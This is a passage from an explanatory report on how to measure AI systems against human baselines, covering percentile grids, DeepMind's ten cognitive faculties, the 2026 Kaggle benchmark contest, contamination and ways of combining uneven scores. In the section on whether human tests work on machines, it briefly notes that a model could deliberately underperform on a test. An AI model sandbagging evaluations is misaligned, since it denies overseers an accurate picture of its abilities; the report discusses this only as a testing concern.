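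A human baseline also depends on whether it counts people who do not finish. *VISTA* (2026) describes the human study behind ARC-AGI-3, in which 486 members of the public took part, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for a level is the median among those who completed it. If only four of the ten completed a level, the median finisher did better than about three-quarters of the people tested, rather than half.

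Easy tasks cause the opposite problem. If 30% of people get full marks on a test, a system with full marks outperforms only 70% of people. It cannot reach the 90th percentile, however capable it is, unless the test also measures something else, such as speed.

Romero and colleagues suggest using a language model to estimate how untested people would do on a test. They give the model a question, one group's success rate, and descriptions of that group and a wider one, and the model predicts the wider group's success rate. They then express difficulty on a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, each step up means a tenth as many people in the world would succeed.

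To check the method, the researchers predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a public set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when they used the subgroup's results unadjusted. The method worked less well on international school tests in mathematics and science, where average errors were 12 to 16 points. Its predictions had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83. The method is promising for filling gaps within populations that researchers have already studied. Its estimates for the whole world are much less certain, because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity to check them against.

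### Why no sample can show that a system beats everyone

The grid's Superhuman level requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, and no sample can establish that. If a system beats all 300 participants in a random sample, testers can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the population would do better. With 10,000 participants the limit is 0.03%, or about 2.4 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people.

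Replacing "all humans" with "everyone in the sample" does not help much, because the best score can only stay the same or rise as more people take part. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Showing that a system is superhuman requires finding the best people at the task and comparing the system with them. Chess tournaments and ratings identify the best players, so a program that reliably beats them is very probably better than every human player. Nothing comparable identifies the people who are best at comforting a friend or planning a small company's budget. For such tasks, reporting that a system did better than all 300 people tested, for example, is more informative than calling it superhuman.

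### Recruitment, pay, effort and time

Many researchers compare AI systems with whoever is easiest to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found studies that used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different sets of questions, or reported results without stating their uncertainty.

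Human baselines are also often missing or poorly reported. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

To measure how much the conditions matter, they had 120 people answer questions about 960 images in the main experiment. Sometimes people saw the image for 80 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes, before reading the question. At other times they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and had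 unlimited time.

Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard, since models also receive the question and the image together. But this condition does not show the best that people can do. On a benchmark that tests finding small details in large images, published human accuracy is almost 99%, while the study's participants reached only 60.6% when choosing between two answers. They saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see.

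People who don't try also lower the human standard. Suppose 200 people take a test, and 40 of them click through it without reading. A system that beats 60 of the 160 people who try is at the 37th percentile of that group, which rates as Emerging. If it also beats the other 40, it has outperformed 100 of the 200 people and rates as Competent. Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks for this reason and kept only people who failed at most two.

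Payment affects effort too. *ABC-Bench* checked its biologists' CVs, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them a flat fee for finishing. A flat fee gives people little reason to keep improving an answer, so a bonus for good results would probably produce a stronger baseline.

Preparation also affects the comparison. A language model's training covers almost every field, while even an expert may not have worked on a particular topic for years. *TasteVal* narrowed this gap by paying each of its 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review before starting the task. This is a good approach for tests of expert performance, but for everyday abilities, testing people without preparation may better measure what testers want to know.

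Time limits can change who counts as able to do a task. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, players had a limit of 30 minutes per game, so someone who would have finished in 40 minutes counts as not having finished. A limit is reasonable if speed matters in real use, but then testers should also report how long the system took.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI test. With that information, readers can at least judge whether a baseline is likely to be too low.

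### Should people have tools?

Doctors without reference materials got 22% of Microsoft's hard cases right, while doctors who could use textbooks and web search got 36%. An earlier version of the study, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, tested doctors only without these resources. Its 21 doctors, who also could not consult colleagues, correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the cases. The AI system is well ahead in every version, but testing doctors without reference materials makes its lead look larger than it would be in a hospital.

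Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same tools. This is a sensible starting point, but it does not always make the conditions equal. Martínez notes that GPT-4 could effectively take the bar exam "open-book" because it had absorbed so much text in training, while human candidates had to rely on memory. In such cases, it may be fairer to let people look things up, even if the model has no search tool.

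Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people used for comparison should have tools, including tools that use AI. They suggest the answer may depend on the task. For example, when deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it makes more sense to compare it with someone driving a modern car with safety aids than with someone driving without them, because the modern car is the realistic alternative.

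If the people in the comparison can use AI tools, better tools raise the human standard. Suppose a translation program is at the 60th percentile of professional translators who work unaided. If the translators start using AI and most of them overtake the program, it might drop to the 20th percentile without having changed. People may even use the system being tested. Anyone who submits its answer unchanged will tie with it, so it can outperform only those who use it badly or not at all.

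In *TasteVal*, people and AI systems use the same AI model to write code, but people cannot use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This keeps slow programming from lowering the human score on a test of scientific judgement. The score therefore does not measure how well a researcher with every available tool would do.

To measure progress over time, testers need to set a cutoff date for the tools that people in the comparison can use. Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with today's people, and superintelligence with experts who have only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a cutoff, they point out, people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. Someone choosing between a system and a human worker this year instead needs a baseline in which people use whatever tools they normally would.

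### Groups of experts as a standard

Large organisations can do things that no individual can, such as designing an aircraft. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. The system must reliably beat such groups on virtually all tasks, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They count the best result the group could hypothetically achieve, whether from the whole group or its best member, so adding people never makes the standard easier to meet.

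Nobody could run this comparison as an experiment. Paying 20,000 experts $100,000 a year for ten years would cost $20 billion, and this would test only one group on one task. The experts would also have to avoid everything invented since 2010.

Problems that whole research fields have failed to solve for decades offer a partial substitute, because a system that solves one has done something the field had not. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. But the mathematicians who had tried were not one coordinated team, and many also had other work to do. Success on famous problems is also weak evidence of ability at the other tasks in the definition, such as running a large company, for which there is no list of unsolved problems to check.

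## What tests would be needed to fill in the grid?

To place a system on the grid, testers need tasks that represent most cognitive work, and human results on each task. Morris and colleagues described what such a benchmark should contain but did not write one, because they thought the work very complex and wanted input from many organisations and disciplines.

Some tasks could come from existing collections of language-model tests, such as HELM and BIG-bench. Others would be open-ended or interactive, such as organising a conference for a client who keeps changing the budget, and might need human judgement to score. Morris and colleagues expect these tasks to resemble valued work more closely than standard AI benchmarks or adapted intelligence tests do. However, their scores would be noisier, as with GDPval, whose expert graders often disagreed.

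*Levels of AGI* also calls for tests of three metacognitive abilities. The first is learning new skills, which includes choosing a good way to learn them. The second is knowing when to ask for help, which requires a system to predict how well it will do a task and judge afterwards how well it did. The third is understanding what people know and want, which some psychologists class as a social ability instead.

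A test of asking for help has to include some tasks where the system should ask and some where it shouldn't. If there is no penalty for questions, a system that asks about everything gets full marks. Testers could leave essential information out of half the tasks and deduct a little for each question, so that a system that asks only when it needs to scores highest.

### Ruling a level out and ruling it in

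According to Morris and colleagues, testers can rule out a level by finding ordinary tasks that the system fails, but no finite test can prove that the system has reached that level, because the system might fail the next task.

Under a 90% rule, however, a single failure does not rule out the level, because a system may fail ten tasks in every hundred. Suppose testers draw 100 tasks at random. A system with a true pass rate of exactly 90% would fail 16 or more of them about 4% of the time, and four or fewer about 2% of the time. So 16 or more failures are good evidence against the level, four or fewer are good evidence for it, and anything in between leaves the question open. With 1,000 tasks, the inconclusive range narrows to roughly 85 to 115 failures, or 8.5% to 11.5% of the tasks.

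A random sample of tasks can support a claim that a system has reached a level about as well as it can count against one. But drawing a random sample requires a list of all the tasks, which nobody has made, and people who add tasks to a living benchmark, like the one Morris and colleagues propose, often look for ones that systems fail. If a system passes 90 of 100 tasks and testers then add 20 that they chose because it fails them, its score drops to 75% (90 of 120), although its abilities haven't changed. The new tasks show that the system has weaknesses but not how common they are. Testers could avoid this problem by keeping a sample for estimating the pass rate and a separate list of known failures.

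Google DeepMind has built a benchmark that works like such a list. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, present 544 simple questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that are easy to explain, straightforward for people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Google is now asking the public for more questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that entries are open until December 15.

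The exam also shows that "can do the task" needs a definition. The top five of 18 models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They score 100% if they have several tries at a family of questions and need only one success, but they average 85.8% if they have to get all four versions right across repeated attempts. By that stricter standard, the best model scores 92.4%, and the weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart scores 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

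Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so giving a model a percentile on this stricter measure would require testing how often people get every version right. A benchmark for the grid should state which measure it uses, since a rate of 97% may be fine for drafting emails but not for paying invoices without supervision.

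### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues start from the abilities that tasks draw on rather than the tasks themselves. They use research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to derive eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples of abilities to test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Counting objects in a picture; following speech |
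| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing grammatical sentences; operating a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions; noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching someone; picking up a language |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Recalling the order of events; remembering to do something later |
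| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction; finding the likeliest explanation; analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right; noticing mistakes |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour toward goals | Planning; suppressing a habit; switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in particular fields | Mathematical problems; forming scientific hypotheses |
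| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Inferring what someone believes; negotiating |

Separating the faculties helps testers locate a fault. A system that keeps using a customer's old address after being given a new one has failed at learning, while a system that uses the new address for a week and then loses it has failed at memory. Similarly, generation covers how well a system carries out an action, while planning and reasoning cover deciding which action to take.

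The categories sometimes overlap. Working memory, which holds intermediate results while someone solves a problem, counts as an executive function because it also draws on attention and sometimes reasoning. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it. For example, AI systems already generate images directly, which people cannot do.

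The list leaves out creativity, which Morris and colleagues wanted a benchmark to cover. Burnell and colleagues argue that people disagree too much about the quality of creative work for testers to isolate creativity objectively, though testers can still measure related abilities, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. They also treat speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Propensities are separate too, because they are a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, rather than its abilities.

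### From tasks to a cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks that covers every faculty.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions.
3. Calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, and show the ten results as a profile.

They set five requirements for the tasks. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a low score points to a cause. The questions should be held out, or kept private, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, because systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. They should also vary in format, because the way a test presents a problem can make people and machines do unusually well or badly. A reasoning test might include multiple-choice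 questions, written answers and problems with several steps.

Testers then have to combine the results for each faculty. They could average them, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might work better. This is a family of statistical models that use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. A correct answer to a question that few people get right can then indicate greater ability than a correct answer to an easy one.

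The profile should also show how uncertain each score is. A system may give very different answers when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. Scores are also less certain when tasks are badly worded, too similar to each other, or measure something other than the intended faculty.

Filling in the grid requires more than a profile. A profile compares a system with a broad sample of adults, whereas the grid compares it with people skilled at each task. A system at the 90th percentile for reasoning might therefore still prepare tax returns worse than the median accountant. The grid also counts tasks, while a profile scores faculties such as reasoning, and nobody yet knows how well those scores predict success at tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but say researchers still need to test such links. They consider trials in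 real workflows essential before anyone deploys a system, and say the profile can help explain why it fails.

### Testing metacognition

The route from a faculty to a percentile is easiest to see with an example. Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into three parts:

- Knowledge of one's own limits, memory, ways of learning and habits.
- Monitoring, which includes judging confidence, tracking one's own learning, noticing errors, and knowing where a piece of information came from.
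- Control, which means using that knowledge to correct errors or choose a better way to learn.

One test could measure whether a system's confidence is well calibrated, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Testers could ask the system to state its confidence, but a system that reports its confidence accurately may not use it when deciding what to do. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by a hackathon entrant, suggests a betting game instead, in which the system chooses whether to answer or abstain.

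Suppose a correct answer wins 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. A system that estimates its probability of being right as p should answer if p is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently, if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | Over 50% |
| 3 | Over 75% |
| 9 | Over 90% |

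If a system answers a question when a wrong answer would lose 3 points but abstains when a wrong answer would lose 9, its implied confidence is between 75% and 90%. If it gets only 60% of such questions right, it is overconfident.

The calculation assumes a rational player who tries to maximise the expected score and does not mind risk. Many people dislike risk, so someone who is 95% sure of an answer may still refuse to stake 9 points on it, which would make them look less confident than they are. Testers can check for this by offering people and systems the same bets on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 95 of 100 balls are red. Anyone who refuses that bet too is avoiding risk rather than doubting their knowledge.

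Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. A player who gets 60% of questions right and is always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers are wrong. So the score should also reward higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The betting game does this if testers add up the points, but a player who knows more will also score higher. To limit that effect, testers could choose questions that the system and the people get right about equally often.

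If the system outscores 260 of 400 people, it is at the 65th percentile for this task. The task tests one of the ten abilities that Burnell and colleagues list under metacognition. Finding a percentile for metacognition as a whole would require testing the other nine, for example by checking whether the system notices a mistake it made an hour earlier.

### The gaps and the Kaggle competition

Burnell and colleagues think many useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but they see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They want systems to acquire new skills and keep them over time. Many current systems learn only during training or within a single session, which makes tests of learning especially demanding. A tester might teach a system a company's filing rules and check a month later whether it still follows them.

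To help fill the gaps, DeepMind held a competition in March and April 2026 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. Entrants designed tests for the four faculties with large gaps or for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. In its farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon the original plan. In its battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which opponents, and some versions reverse those strengths during play. In one such game, the model Qwen3-30B found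 an ideal match on its third turn, spent about ten turns rediscovering facts it already had, and failed to adapt when the strengths reversed.

Turn Bench isolates particular decisions well but provides little evidence about human performance. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* reports that all five human testers found the battle games trivial. If only 55% of the population could win, five randomly chosen people would still all win 5% of the time, so five wins can't rule out a share that low. Five people are also too few to distinguish the 50th percentile from the 90th. According to the same account, the games do not closely match real work, and the results may not hold if the instructions are reworded.

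According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, Eros GenAI won a grand prize for GAUGE, which measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article, which promotes no-code software, also relays complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. Readers' impressions are weak evidence of who wrote something, and an AI-written benchmark could still be good. It matters more whether the benchmark's answers are correct and whether its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability.

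Other entries show why a model can't be assigned a level on the grid without human results for comparison. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), from the metacognition track, gave seven models 100 questions in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and Gemma-3-27B last with 0.30. These scores rank the models, but 0.58 could be above or below the human median. An entry described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) compares work schedules with the best possible one, which a program can calculate. This gives the score a fixed meaning, but a schedule 10% worse than the ideal might be better or worse than what most managers could produce.

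### Private tests and outside scrutiny

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in a benchmark, but has memorised the answers to a random quarter of the benchmark. It gets all of the memorised tasks right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 25 + 45 = 70%.

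Private questions reduce this risk but make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. They also require people to trust whoever runs the test, which is awkward when a company grades its own models alongside its rivals'. Burnell and colleagues therefore want both private questions and an independent audit. The Kaggle competition prioritized openness instead. According to a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Kaggle's hackathons were partly intended to produce open-source results that would benefit people other than the entrants. Once a test is public, though, its questions can enter the training data of later models. Testers can reuse the design of a public game, but they need new private versions of it to measure those models.

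Humanity's First Exam combines the two approaches by publishing 112 of its 544 questions and keeping the other 432 private. Readers can judge the style and quality of the public questions, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones may have been exposed to them before. But this check can detect only large differences. If DeepMind released whole families of questions together, 28 families are public. A model that passes 86% of families overall would usually pass between 20 and 27 of those 28 (71% to 96%) just from chance variation.

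Developers can still tune a model to a private test without seeing the questions if they can submit many versions, see each score, and keep whichever changes raise it. Adding new tasks helps, but each one needs its own human baseline before it can count toward a percentile. Maintaining a living benchmark therefore means collecting new human baselines for as long as it is in use.

Secrecy matters even more for tests of dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues lean toward testing skills such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, because a general system might have these skills and most of them also have good uses. Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion under social cognition. Morris and colleagues want testers to run such tests in a closed environment, and warn that a public benchmark could help malicious people improve a model's harmful skills. An auditor could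 check the tests without publishing them.

### Testing a model or a whole system

Besides a model, a deployed AI system may include standing instructions, a search engine, a place to run code, and the ability to call other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how the parts work, and it may be impossible to separate them. Testing the model alone would also give little information about how the product performs in use.

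The drawback is that the same model can get different ratings with a different harness, the software around it. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. Such software played a large part in the entry that won the first milestone prize in the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize (2026) describes the entry as a small open-source language model that writes and runs Python code, treating each game as a programming problem. Its score can't be credited to the language model alone, because it also depends on the code and the harness.

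The grid and the profile need different rules for tool use. For the grid, a system that uses a search engine to answer a historical question has done the task, provided that users will have the same search engine. For a profile, the same result does not measure the system's memory of historical facts. Burnell and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that testers have to decide for each test. One solution is to run the memory test with search off and the work test with search on, and to publish both results. If testers cannot turn search off, they can ask about invented events described to the system earlier, which no search engine could find.

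Testers should also record the exact configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and time allowed. Otherwise, if the score is higher a month later, nobody can tell whether the model or its search engine improved.

### Do tests designed for people work on machines?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have spent decades checking how well their tests predict people's success at school and work. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* notes that little comparable evidence exists for language models. A person who plans well in a simple game can probably also plan a week's work, because both draw on much the same abilities. A model might have learned the game from text about similar games, so its score may not show how well it would plan a week's work.

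Another problem is that language models receive text as numerical codes for pieces of words, while people see letters. A model's score on a spelling test may therefore depend more on how it receives text than on what it knows about words. Burnell and colleagues treat text as a separate kind of perception for this reason, and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

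When a test uses pictures, it can be hard to tell why a model failed. In Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that the most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. A model could therefore fail a planning test that uses pictures because it misread the picture. Testers can check whether the picture was the obstacle by seeing if the model solves the same problem in words.

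A model's score also may not reflect its full ability, because the score depends partly on how testers phrase the instructions and because a model could in principle underperform deliberately. *Designing Games for LLMs* therefore recommends testing with many different prompts and reporting the range of results, which is more informative than a single score. If testers instead keep only the system's best result from 20 prompts but give people one set of instructions, the comparison favours the system.

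Despite these problems, tests designed for people may still be useful for machines, but testers need to validate them again by checking whether different tests of the same ability agree for AI systems and whether the scores predict failures in real work. Without that evidence, a score on a planning test shows how well a system does on that test, but only weakly supports claims about its ability to plan.

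According to the "Cognitive Dark Matter" argument, some abilities are hard to test because they shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, much as dark matter cannot be seen directly. A finished report, for example, does not show its writer's doubts or rejected ideas. Models learn largely from finished work, and most benchmarks score finished answers, so models and benchmarks can both miss the same abilities. Examples include metacognition and learning over long periods, which are also among the gaps that Burnell and colleagues identify.

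Behavioural tests may still be able to measure such abilities, even if this account of the gaps is plausible. If an ability affects what a system can do, testers can look for a situation in which having it changes the result, as the betting game does for confidence. A record of each step can also help. In one of Turn Bench's farm games, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", then decided that it had to finish what it had started. The final result shows only a loss, but the record suggests that the model noticed its error and did not correct it. Because a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its choice, testers could check this explanation by pointing out the error in some games and not in others. If the model keeps building even when told, its problem is probably not a failure to notice.

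## Can uneven scores be combined into one rating?

Testers who score a system on many abilities often want to combine the results into one rating. This is hard because most AI systems have jagged profiles, scoring far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term "jagged" to a 2023 paper that Ethan Mollick co-wrote. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. A year later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence".

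### Measuring jaggedness

People have uneven abilities too, so Morris and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, measure it relative to people. They count a system as smooth if it is better or worse than people by the same amount at everything. For each task they calculate

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

where x is the system's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. A z of 1 means that the system is one standard deviation above the human average. They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, because otherwise one vastly superhuman result could swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the system's z values.

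They illustrate the method with the AIME 2025 mathematics exam and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. People average 6.24 out of 15 on the exam, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | Exam score | z | Puzzle score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
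| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests but improved most on the puzzles, where the earlier model was weak. It therefore had a higher average and lower jaggedness than the earlier model.

J depends heavily on the choice of tests. A model with full marks on both would have a z of 2.50 on the exam and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its J would be 0.47 even though it showed no weakness on either test. The human scores also come from different groups, since Morris and colleagues describe the exam average as an expert one. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would be further ahead in mathematics and look more jagged.

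Like the spread in the 2021 generality formula, J is zero for a system that is equally bad at everything, so it needs to be used with a measure of performance.

### Why an average can mislead users

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system cares how well it will do on their particular task, and that may be very different from its average performance. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are things the system knows, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans.

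Suppose half of a bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, the simple average suggests that the bridge is safe, but the walker is right to refuse to cross because half the spans are too long.

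Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is now much safer, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In Gans' model, making a system larger likewise reduces its errors without making it more even.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the system knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between these points, the correct answer wanders unpredictably and the system has to interpolate. If the nearest known answers on either side of a task are at distances a and b, the expected squared error is ab ÷ (a + b), which is zero at a known answer and largest midway between two. The average gap between known answers is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, because longer gaps contain more tasks. The expected squared error for a random task is then 1/(3λ).

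A good reason to publish more than an average is that users who can see the gaps in a system's abilities can pick out the safe tasks, and so benefit from it even if it is too unreliable to use for everything. Users who cannot see the gaps should rely on the system only if they can tolerate the resulting errors.

Gans' model is a problem for benchmarks that give equal weight to regions containing very different numbers of tasks. A test that samples tasks at random from a user's own work avoids this problem because it already includes the long gaps in the right proportion. The claim that growth leaves the unevenness in place also depends on the assumption that new knowledge lands at random. Developers who filled the longest gaps first would make the system more even.

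### From a theory of human abilities to an AGI score

The best-known attempt at a single rating, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives equal weight to broad areas of ability. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's test results correlate. The theory is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as remembering pairs of items at the bottom. Most major human intelligence tests now follow it.

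Hendrycks and colleagues combine ten broad abilities into one AGI score. Each ability is worth 10%, which is divided among narrower abilities, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
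| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4% | 4% |
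| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 also got full marks in mathematics, but neither model could store new long-term memories. Both scored 0 out of 4 on avoiding invented facts.

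These results date from October 2025. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the totals apply only to those two models.

People produce the score by judging a list of tasks by hand, rather than using a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as protection against models that have learned a particular benchmark, and accept that different graders may reach different totals. They also say other weights could be reasonable. Some of their own weights are hard to defend. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%.

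It is also unclear how most people would score. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, but describe 100% as mastery of every tested ability. A college degree implies less than that, so a typical graduate would probably score below 100%. Burnell and colleagues list this work among efforts that lack robust comparisons with people. GPT-5's score of 57% is a share of the available points. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 beat 57% of adults or had 57% of a person's abilities.

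The cap of 10% per domain prevents superhuman mathematics from making up for more than one missing ability, but it also hides how far a system exceeds the requirements in its strongest domains. A system that solves research problems gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that has only mastered the listed school and college topics.

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because strengths can disguise weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot store memories can reread an entire project every time someone asks a question, and a model that invents facts can search the web. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and will not work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Testers can reasonably give credit for a workaround such as web search when they are testing whether a system can do a job, but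 the job has to be long enough to show whether the workaround succeeds.

### Which average suits which purpose?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten domains equally, so their total score is the arithmetic mean of the domain scores. They warn that this total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new.

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero, and so is the minimum. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, also counts as zero. The table shows how these values change as the weakest domain improves while the other nine stay at 90%.

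| Weakest domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 84% | 81% | 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arithmetic mean suits separate tasks, where a zero in one domain doesn't affect work in the others. If an office receives equal numbers of requests in all ten domains and passes the system's failures to a person, the system handles 81% of the requests.

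The geometric mean suits projects in which every step must succeed. Suppose a project has one step from each domain, each score is the chance that its step succeeds, and failures are independent. The chance of finishing is then the product of the ten scores, so the project always fails if any score is zero. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as their chance of finishing.

The harmonic mean is appropriate if the scores are speeds and the system has to do the same amount of each kind of work, because the slowest kind takes the most time. The minimum suits someone who needs a guarantee, such as a manager who will let a system do unpredictable work unsupervised and cannot tolerate a bad failure.

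The grid uses a different rule, based on the share of tasks a system passes. If each of ten domains counted as one task and the system had to pass 90% of them, it could qualify by passing nine, even if it scored zero on the tenth. Morris and colleagues now describe a system's level as a floor, with its strengths as spikes above it. Taken literally, the floor is the system's lowest score, which is a much stricter standard than doing well at "most" tasks.

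### Fourati's penalty for unevenness

Every average in the table belongs to one family, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to penalise weak domains. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

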